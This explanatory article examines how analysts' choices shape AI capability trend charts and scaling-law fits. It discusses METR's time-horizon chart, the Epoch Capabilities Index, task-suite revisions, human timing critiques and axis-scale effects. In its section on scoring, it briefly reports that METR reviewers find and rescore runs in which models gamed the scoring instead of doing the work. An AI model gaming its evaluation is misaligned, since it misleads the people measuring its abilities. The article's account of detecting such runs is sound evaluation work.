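# Researcher Degrees of Freedom in AI Capability Trend Charts and Scaling-Law Fits

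## How a trend chart or scaling law is made, and where choices enter

A capability trend chart plots a measure of what AI models can do against time, usually with one point per model at its release date and a line through the points. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen) from its size, amount of training data or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Researchers, investors and governments use both to judge how fast AI is improving and what to expect next.

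The best-known trend chart comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and shows how long a software task AI models can complete. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), the chart helped set off calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. People compare it with two famous curves, Moore's law for computer chips and the Keeling Curve for carbon dioxide in the air. The paper points out that those curves track physical quantities, while the height of a point on METR's chart is a statistical estimate that depends on how researchers chose to make it.

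### Researcher degrees of freedom

Such decisions are usually called "researcher degrees of freedom", a term from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced it in *False-Positive Psychology* for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which measures to combine. More generally, the term refers to the defensible choices an analyst can make between raw data and published result. A specification is one complete set of these choices, and each specification yields one result.

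In about 30 articles from a single journal, Simmons and colleagues found that researchers who discarded slow reaction times set the cut-off anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of those cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can defend any of them.

Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments in which no effect existed, so a conventional significance test with a 5% threshold should give a false positive one time in twenty. They generated 15,000 random samples, each with two groups of 20 people, and let an imaginary researcher make some choices about the data and analysis. Measuring two outcomes instead of one, and reporting whichever analysis worked, raised the false-positive rate to 9.5%. Adding ten people per group when the first test failed gave 7.7%. The option of adjusting for gender gave 11.7%, and running three conditions and choosing which to compare gave 12.6%. All four freedoms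 together gave 60.7%, about the same as running eighteen independent tests. They also used such freedoms in a real experiment with students and, with legitimate statistics, got the false result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger.

Simmons and colleagues were not accusing researchers of cheating, and the statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, went further, arguing that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. Suppose a theory predicts that Democrats and Republicans will perform differently on a maths test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. The researcher could explain the pattern if it appeared only among men, or only among women. The researcher looks at the data, picks the analysis that seems sensible and runs it once. With different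 data, a different analysis would have seemed just as sensible, and the 5% significance threshold does not account for this. Only preregistration, which means fixing the analysis before the relevant data exist, prevents the problem.

Gelman and Loken add that all this would matter much less with large effects, large samples and small measurement errors. AI progress meets the first of these conditions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's chart, puts the reach of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at tasks of about 2 seconds and that of its o3 (2025) at 110 minutes. That 3,300-fold rise would remain under any rule about outliers. Choices matter for finer claims, such as how long a doubling takes, whether the pace changed in a particular year, or when the line will cross some threshold. For example, the paper reports that o3 lies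 above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), a result that held under a different way of scoring the tasks. If o3 had landed below the line, a test for a slowdown would have seemed just as natural.

### Time horizons and doubling times

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which the model is estimated to succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues first compute this horizon for each model, then draw the trend in a separate step.

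First they time skilled people on a set of tasks and have each AI model attempt the same tasks. For each model they then fit the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the model's probability of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ is an S-curve that turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the model has even odds of success. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeeded half the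 time. Other analysts change the shape of this curve or use the same β for every model, which affects the estimates somewhat.

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, measured by how long they take people. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person would, though the horizon is often mistaken for the time it spends working. The AI's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, though the horizon is often taken to mean a 50% chance on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

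In the second step Kwa and colleagues plot each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

ln h = a + b × date.

This is the same as saying that h grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage per day. The horizon has doubled once ln h has risen by ln 2, or about 0.693, so

doubling time = ln 2 / b.

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), or about 3.4-fold growth per year.

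On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two minutes is as tall as the step from one hour to two hours. Anything that doubles at regular intervals therefore forms a straight line. On an ordinary axis tall enough for a 12-hour horizon, GPT-4's four minutes would sit at about half a percent of the height, and every earlier model would be indistinguishable from zero.

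The first step does not use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian stress this because it means the exponential growth comes from the data, not from the way METR estimates horizons.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR needs tasks that people have timed, and most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) have no such timings. A single benchmark also separates models only for a short period, because weak models all score near 0% on a hard benchmark and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore combines many benchmarks (41 by June 2026) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model gets a number for its ability and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles have ratings.

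The formula, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses the same S-curve as METR's:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that differs between benchmarks. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people to complete. Here D is not known in advance, so the fit estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, using models tested on several of the same benchmarks to link them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, after dropping every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They acknowledge that their main simplification is using one number for each model's capability, which cannot fully describe what the model can do.

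The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale using one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande. For the public index, Epoch AI instead set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

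The ECI has no doubling time of its own. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To express this as a doubling time, they compared their capability scores (C) with METR's horizons (h) for the same models and fitted the conversion h = exp(3.69C − 4.58). Multiplying 3.69 by 0.55 gives a yearly rise in ln h of about 2.03, which corresponds to a doubling time of roughly four months. Their footnote gives this figure, but their main text gives around five months, and both numbers are in circulation. The difference is small, and the confidence interval for the yearly rise alone allows anything from 3.4 to 5 months.

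### Scaling laws

A scaling law has no dates in it. The horizontal axis shows an input, such as training compute, and the vertical axis shows loss, where lower is better. The basic form is a falling power law with a floor:

L = E + A × x^(−k).

L is the loss, x is the input, and A and k are constants that the analyst fits. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however large x became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The loss above the floor shrinks by the same proportion every time x doubles. If k is 0.3, each doubling cuts it by about 19%, and halving it takes about ten times the input. The Chinchilla formula splits the falling term in two, one for model size and one for data.

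After the floor is subtracted from the loss, the points fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Nobody observes the floor, so it has to be estimated as part of the fit. In an invented example, the loss is 3.0, 2.5 and 2.25 at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. A curve with a floor of 2 passes exactly through all three points and predicts a loss of 2.06 at 10,000 units. An analyst who thinks the smallest model is unrepresentative might drop it and fit a power law with no floor, which passes exactly through the other two points. That curve predicts a loss of 1.82 at 10,000 units, below the first curve's floor.

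### Eight places to choose

For most trend charts, the analyst chooses tasks, scores them, converts the scores to a scale, chooses models, assigns each a date, chooses a curve, fits it and extends it. METR documents its practice unusually well, so its chart is a good example of each stage.

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, ranging from one-second snippets to projects of up to thirty hours, and METR has since enlarged the set to 228. To estimate how long each task takes a human, METR pays professionals to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. For the 29% of tasks in the larger set without usable timings, it used an expert's estimate. Leaving out failed attempts is also a choice. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with the failures counted and got horizons 28 to 47% longer.

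Scoring a model involves many judgement calls. METR first tries each model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. It currently runs the model six times on each task. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold for success. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the work, and they decide how to rescore them. METR then places the model on a scale, in this case the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. For this step, Kwa and colleagues also had to decide how much each task should count. Because many tasks are similar, they weighted each one by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

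Which models appear on a chart depends on a frontier rule, such as including only models that set a record when they came out, and on which models evaluators had time to test. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in August 2026 it still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Chart makers must also choose how to date each model. Kwa and colleagues use the day a lab first announced it publicly. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so they tested a close substitute and plotted it at GPT-3's release date.

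People argue most about the last three stages. METR chose an exponential over a straight line or a hyperbola because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. Fitting involves settings that few readers look at, such as regularisation, a penalty that holds estimates back from extreme values. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation that had affected its published horizons. Finally, Kwa and colleagues chose one month of human work, or 167 hours, as the threshold to extrapolate to.

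### Why trends are unusually exposed

Analysts of AI trends have to wait for companies to release more models before they can enlarge a small sample, whereas psychologists can recruit more people. Kwa and colleagues based their six-year trend on 12 frontier models, only seven of which were from 2024 and 2025. Because there were so few, they had little confidence in the faster trend for those two years. Dropping one of the seven as an outlier removes a seventh of the data for that period.

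The points also share errors, because all the models attempt the same tasks. A batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every horizon at once. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the line up a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so Kwa and colleagues trust their doubling time more than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's results support this. No variation in the treatment of human times changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date at which the line reaches a threshold by about eight months at the 207-day pace. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, because METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks.

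Steady growth in both the ECI and METR's chart is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the two cover many of the same models and the conversion between them was fitted to METR's horizons.

The forecast also extends far beyond the data. Getting from o3's 110 minutes to a month of work takes about six and a half doublings. At 207 days each, that is 3.7 years, or 3.0 to 4.3 years across the confidence interval, with the choices of tasks, models and curve held fixed. The most recent points have the most influence on the end of the line and are also the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for many of those are guesses. Two months later, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours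 were unreliable with its task suite.

Cotra, who now works at METR, has described how this affected her forecast. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The 2019–2025 trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but recent doublings looked faster, so she raised her median guess to 24 hours. By March she thought that guess was much too conservative. It was also beyond the range the suite could measure reliably. That November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

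## Choosing the tasks and benchmarks

A time horizon measures a model's performance on a particular set of tasks. Changing the tasks changes the same models' horizons and can also change how fast horizons grow. METR has replaced its task set twice, so its published results show how much the choice of tasks matters.

### Three versions of METR's suite

The 170 tasks in METR's first suite, Time Horizon 1.0, came from three collections. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, counts 66 software tasks that take people 30 seconds or less; 97 tasks from HCAST, which take from about a minute to 30 hours; and seven AI research tasks that take at least eight hours. In January 2026 METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1, which added tasks that take people longer, removed some flawed tasks and changed the software that runs the tests.

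With the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. Newer models cannot explain this, because Claude Opus 4.5 was the top model on both versions. Its horizon rose only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, so the line got steeper mostly because the new suite put earlier models further behind later ones. The new tasks and new testing software were introduced together, and the two doubling times do not show how much each contributed. The start date also matters. Measured from 2021, the trend looked similar on both suites. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the same update, reports that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (a doubling time of 110 days), compared with about threefold before 2024.

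In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues made a bigger change. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). Both the tasks and the models were new. Newer models clearly played a part, since Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon on the same 1.1 suite. But researchers can't use the old suite to measure how large that part was, because its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. Separating the two effects would require fitting a trend on the new tasks using only models up to Opus 4.5. The difference between that trend's doubling time and 131 days would be the effect of the tasks, and the change in doubling time after adding the latest models would be the effect of the models.

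Joining results from different versions of a task suite can badly distort a trend. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the old tasks in February, and Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on the new ones in November. Connecting those two points gives 1.2 doublings in nine months, or a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice the 3.6 months that METR found within its new suite. The 12-hour figure was already very uncertain, and tasks of the same length may be harder for AI in one suite than in the other.

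### The same method on other benchmarks

All versions of METR's task suite consist mainly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. To find out whether other skills follow the same trend, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Each benchmark needed some estimate of how long its questions take people, and public scores for many leading models. It also added a term to account for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

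Most leaderboards publish only a model's overall percentage, which cannot determine both the horizon h and the steepness β. For those benchmarks, the researchers set β to 0.6, its average on METR's own suite, and found the h that would produce the reported score. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, this method showed the horizon growing faster than detailed scores did, because the true β there is much higher than 0.6.

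On software, science questions and maths contests, leading models had horizons from 50 to more than 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On computer use (clicking through websites and desktop programs), horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR put the median doubling time across the benchmarks at about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months, although Tesla's rate works out at 20 months. Even METR's range corresponds to anything from 1.6-fold to 28-fold growth per year.

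No domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential, so that conclusion survived the change of benchmark. The rate and the level did not.

METR also excluded a benchmark from its time-horizon comparison if longer tasks were barely harder than short ones (β below 0.25) for more than half the models. Video questions failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so extending the curve to 50% accuracy would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. Excluding such benchmarks is reasonable, but it limits the comparison to skills for which the method works.

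The human times were also rough. For one maths benchmark a researcher timed himself, and for another he estimated the times from his own experience of the contest. These benchmarks also mostly leave out skills that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on.

### Witkin's objections to the tasks and the timings

Nathan Witkin thinks METR's chart has too many flaws to support any meaningful conclusion. He starts with the tasks, citing differences from real work that METR itself listed. A computer can score every task. The tasks involve no other agents, rarely limit resources, seldom punish a single mistake and take place in settings that change only when the AI changes them. METR researchers rated the tasks on 16 such "messiness factors". On the messiest half, no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin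 argues that this should have been the headline result. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite to their descriptions. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. Memorised answers would raise scores on only some tasks.

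His main complaint is about the people who set the human times. METR had 286 successful human attempts on its 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, mostly from people in its staff's professional network. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed, so an average worker could earn more by going slowly. METR watched 50 recordings of these attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That may help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found AI difficulty almost flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. METR also found that engineers who maintained the code in question were 5 to 18 times faster than its hired workers.

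One of the original METR paper's main authors has since written about its limitations. He concedes that leading engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, and that other reasonable ways of handling human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, using an ordinary average of the successful times instead of a geometric mean would raise horizons by about 25%. He still stands by the trend's slope because random errors in the human times had little effect on it. The tasks also span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, so he expects that even errors that grow with length would not change the slope much.

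Witkin disagrees about errors in the recorded times that grow with task length. A task of a few seconds takes almost anyone a few seconds, but a specialist might finish a "long" task in a fraction of the recorded time. Correcting for this would shorten the times at the long end of the scale and make the trend less steep.

Time horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is 11.7 doublings. Suppose the 2 seconds is right but a specialist could do o3's 110-minute tasks five times faster. The rise would then be roughly 9.4 doublings, and the doubling time would increase from 207 days to about 260. If the specialist were 18 times faster, it would be about 320 days. Horizons would still have grown exponentially, but they would reach the month-long threshold years later because the trend line would be both lower and flatter.

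Whether this is a correction depends on whom the horizon is supposed to describe. The maintainers already knew the code, and METR deliberately measures how long a task takes someone without that background, such as a new hire, so the slower times are the right ones for its purpose. In METR's note, a colleague of the author raises a more awkward problem, which is that a consistent error in the estimated times for the longest tasks could distort the apparent speedup in progress in 2025.

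Witkin correctly observes that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. He predicted that intervals for those times would be enormous. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to the horizons, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14% and barely changed the doubling time. This analysis addresses only random error, the easier half of Witkin's complaint. Given this result, his conclusion seems too strong for the long-run trend but quite reasonable for any single model's horizon.

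### Tasks that are easy to check

An evaluator who wants to test many models cheaply needs tasks that a computer can grade. AI companies also need such tasks for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The skills that are easiest to benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train, and a chart of those skills tends to show faster progress than a chart of all work would.

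According to METR, any task that can be graded automatically can also be used for training. To write tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance, evaluators would essentially have to build more realistic training environments than AI companies do, which is hard.

This can happen without anyone trying to raise a score on the chart. In 2025, frontier horizons were between one and four hours. METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*. HCAST's published descriptions show that most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems, which companies were already training their models to do. With so few tasks, one or two successes can noticeably change a horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks but none of the six two- to four-hour tasks, and the fitted curve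 gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. An author of METR's paper replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of his list of concerns.

Other results point to a gap between work that is easy to check and work that is not. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but did much worse when they needed strategic judgment or had to anticipate an adversary.

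METR's November update tested judgment directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show lower performance, but not whether models are improving more slowly. To compare rates of improvement, METR would need to score several generations of models on the same judgment tasks.

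### Benchmarks that run out

Researchers also stop using benchmarks when models become too good at them, and replace them with harder ones. With the S-curve that the ECI uses, a fixed gain in capability adds about five times as many percentage points to a score near 50% as to one near 5% or 95%. Scores on a benchmark therefore rise fastest halfway through its life.

The replacements are not a random sample of hard tasks. METR acknowledges in its note on limitations that developers, itself included, mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. Tasks that will stay out of reach for a decade rarely make useful benchmarks. METR suspected a similar bias in its nine-benchmark comparison, since people may publish benchmarks in fields where they expect quick progress. Putting all scores on a common scale, as the ECI does, removes the distortion from the S-curve,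 but the result still omits skills that nobody chose to test.

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's enlarged suite was already close to the limit of what it could measure. Cotra counted 19 tasks in the enlarged suite that took people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

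Longer tasks are expensive to make. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

Evaluators must also decide what counts as one task. Cotra points out that several people can rarely share an hour of debugging, but they can divide up a month-long software project. If most month-long projects are collections of shorter jobs, an AI that can do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete a project of almost any size. METR tries to use only tasks that can't easily be split into independent parts, and treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This rule is harder to apply to longer tasks, and an evaluator who applies it loosely may measure longer time horizons for the same models.

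An analyst who picks benchmarks after seeing the scores has even more freedom. If two equally good models are compared on nine benchmarks, and each has an even and independent chance of leading on each one, the newer model will lead on at least four about 75% of the time. Its developer could then publish an accurate table of four benchmarks that shows the newer model winning on all of them. Similarly, someone choosing from METR's nine benchmarks could report a doubling time of less than three months or of well over a year, using accurate data both times.

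### Benchmarks against work inside AI companies

One way around these problems is to measure AI on work that people want done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers how the company's researchers use coding agents, and Google has begun to publish similar figures. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses both to argue that benchmark charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He thinks METR and the forecasters did their best before real-world data existed, and blames the exaggeration on a bias towards tasks that a computer can mark.

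For each company, Naam takes the length of task that AI completes there 80% of the time and compares it with three benchmark-based figures. He gets two of them by converting ECI scores into METR horizons, one for the models the companies measured and one for the most capable models available on September 1, 2026. The third comes from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that forecast superhuman AI within a few years.

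| Benchmark-based figure (80% success) | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI converted to METR horizon, same models | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI converted to METR horizon, September frontier | 133 | 177 |

The last row uses a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Comparing with the September frontier instead of matched models makes the gap four times larger.

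The conversion also gives a higher figure than METR's own measurements suggest. METR originally found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. At that ratio, its November maximum of 27 hours suggests an 80% horizon of roughly five to seven hours, well short of the conversion's 26.7 hours. Dividing that horizon by OpenAI's 12 minutes gives a ratio between 22 and 34, which is still very large and is close to Naam's figure for matched models.

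The comparison also depends on the chosen success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. If that figure and the 12-minute horizon at 80% success describe the same kind of work, the internal horizon at 50% success is around two hours, about ten times as long. That gap is wider than in METR's data, so Naam's ratios would be roughly half as large at 50%.

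Averages also hide big differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. These differences help reconcile Naam's 12 minutes with a claim from two months earlier. A September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claimed that the company's systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can manage some tasks of that length and still fail more than a fifth of the time on much shorter ones.

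Naam responds to three objections, including that the ECI may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The mismatch between the ECI and METR's direct results supports the first of these. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because, he says, the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

The remaining objection is that some tasks are impossible. If 15% of the tasks at a company are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any length. METR's note on limitations makes the same point about its own suite, where a few broken tasks could reduce every model's 99% horizon to zero. METR can remove broken tasks from a benchmark, but people at work often discover that a task is impossible only by trying it.

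Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If the slower growth continues, it would matter more than the size of the gap, since a gap with a constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged. But the finding covers only four months at one company, and the set of tasks was not fixed. OpenAI reports that its researchers gave agents increasingly complex work over the year. If tasks of the same length became harder, the measured horizon would grow more slowly than the agents improved.

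## Choosing the measure and the scale of the vertical axis

Whether progress is speeding up depends on the units of the vertical axis, so two analysts can agree on the tasks, the models and every score and still reach different answers. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Over much the same period, METR reports time horizons doubling every few months. On linear axes, the ECI trend is a straight line, while METR's curves upward ever more steeply.

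### The same three models on four scales

Suppose three models come out a year apart, and each must give a ten-token answer that counts only if every token is right (a token is a word or part of a word). If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. The table also shows the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which the S-curve in METR's and Epoch AI's formulas converts into a probability.

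| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens correct | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Slowing |
| Log-odds of a correct token | 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | Roughly steady |
| Whole answers correct | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.90 | Accelerating |
| Log-odds of a correct whole answer | −6.9 | −0.6 | 2.2 | Slowing |

The models rank in the same order on all four measures. The choice of measure determines whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, and so whether progress appears to be accelerating.

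Calculus gives the general rule. If y is one measure and g(y) is the same measure on a new scale, the curvature of the new line over time is

g′(y) × y″ + g″(y) × (y′)².

Here y′ is the pace of progress on the old scale and y″ is the acceleration. If y rises in a straight line, y″ is zero, and any curvature on the new chart comes from g, the change of scale. Two scales are certain to give the same answer about whether progress is accelerating only if they differ by a fixed shift and a fixed multiple, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

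A sudden change in slope is harder to remove by rescaling the vertical axis than a gradual bend is. If the slope doubles overnight, a smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after by the same factor, so the slope still doubles at that moment.

An analyst who reports an acceleration therefore has to state the scale. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before testing them for acceleration. On that scale, a constant doubling time counts as steady progress, and acceleration means that the doubling time is getting shorter.

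### The dispute over emergent abilities

The ten-token example is a small version of an argument from 2023. The year before, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) had catalogued tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities appear without warning as models grow, nobody can forecast which abilities the next model will gain.

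Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the apparent jumps in ability came from the scoring. GPT-3 models seemed to improve abruptly on arithmetic problems under all-or-nothing marking, but the improvement became gradual when the researchers gave credit for nearly correct answers. When they kept the strict marking but used many more test questions, they found that the smaller models scored slightly above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both strict. By scoring image-recognition models strictly, they also made those models appear to gain abilities suddenly.

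Their explanation for the shape of the curves is good, but the jumps still matter. Someone who wants a sum done needs every digit to be right, so the change from 0.001 to 0.90 is the one they care about. The practical question is whether a forecaster tracking a smoother measure could have predicted the jump.

Later work found that this is only partly possible. On multiple-choice questions, for example, a model's probability of giving the right answer can rise smoothly while its score jumps, because the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to predict the benchmark scores of two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four of eight tasks and off by an average of 6.9 points on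 the other four, where scores also varied a lot between copies of the same model saved close together in training. Benchmark scores are therefore much more predictable than the 2022 catalogue suggested, but some still vary by a few points, which is often the size of the difference between two competing models.

Partial credit also reveals differences between models with fewer observations than pass-or-fail marking does. For this reason, METR (2026) prefers continuous scores for its "expenditure horizon", which compares spending on AI agents with spending on human labour.

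### Lewis's argument that the ECI and time horizons are one picture

Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the two best-known charts of AI progress. Lewis argues that the roughly straight ECI line and the exponential rise in time horizons are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis, and that neither shows the true shape of AI progress.

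As evidence, he replaced each model's horizon on METR's chart with the percentage of METR's tasks it completed. The result looks much like METR's logarithmic chart, with a straight line up to about 2024 and a steeper one afterwards. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points, so the range from 0% to 100% covers only about 17 doublings. The models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6 already span more than 14 of them.

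The match is close because every model attempts nearly all of METR's tasks, so a model's total score contains almost all the information that the fitted curve uses to estimate its ability. METR's formula treats the logarithm of the horizon as that ability, so exponentiating the score gives nearly the same horizons as METR's more elaborate method.

Lewis then suggests that the exponential comes from people, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability. Research on how long people take to answer test questions supports this, since differences in ability roughly multiply the time taken. If he is right, steady gains in an AI's ability will appear as exponential growth in any measure based on human time.

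Lewis also shows what follows from treating hours as the natural unit. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes, which is larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. (METR's January figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 leads to the same conclusion.) Lewis finds this absurd for a minor version update, but anything that doubles behaves this way, and somebody who pays for work by the hour might reasonably count in hours. Lewis grants that possibility, but points out that horizons rose from about one hour to about five while METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity between −20% and +20%.

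#### The speed-up of 2024

The choice of scale could matter most for the acceleration in both charts. Epoch AI found that progress in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024 and horizon growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. It notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and of reinforcement learning.

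Lewis proposes another explanation. METR's original suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the percentage score starts to climb faster at about 25%, roughly where models run out of short tasks. Completing a long task is like getting many short steps right in a row, so a small gain on each step produces a large gain on the whole task, as in the ten-token example. The longer tasks would therefore separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, and the score would climb faster once models reached them, even if progress were steady.

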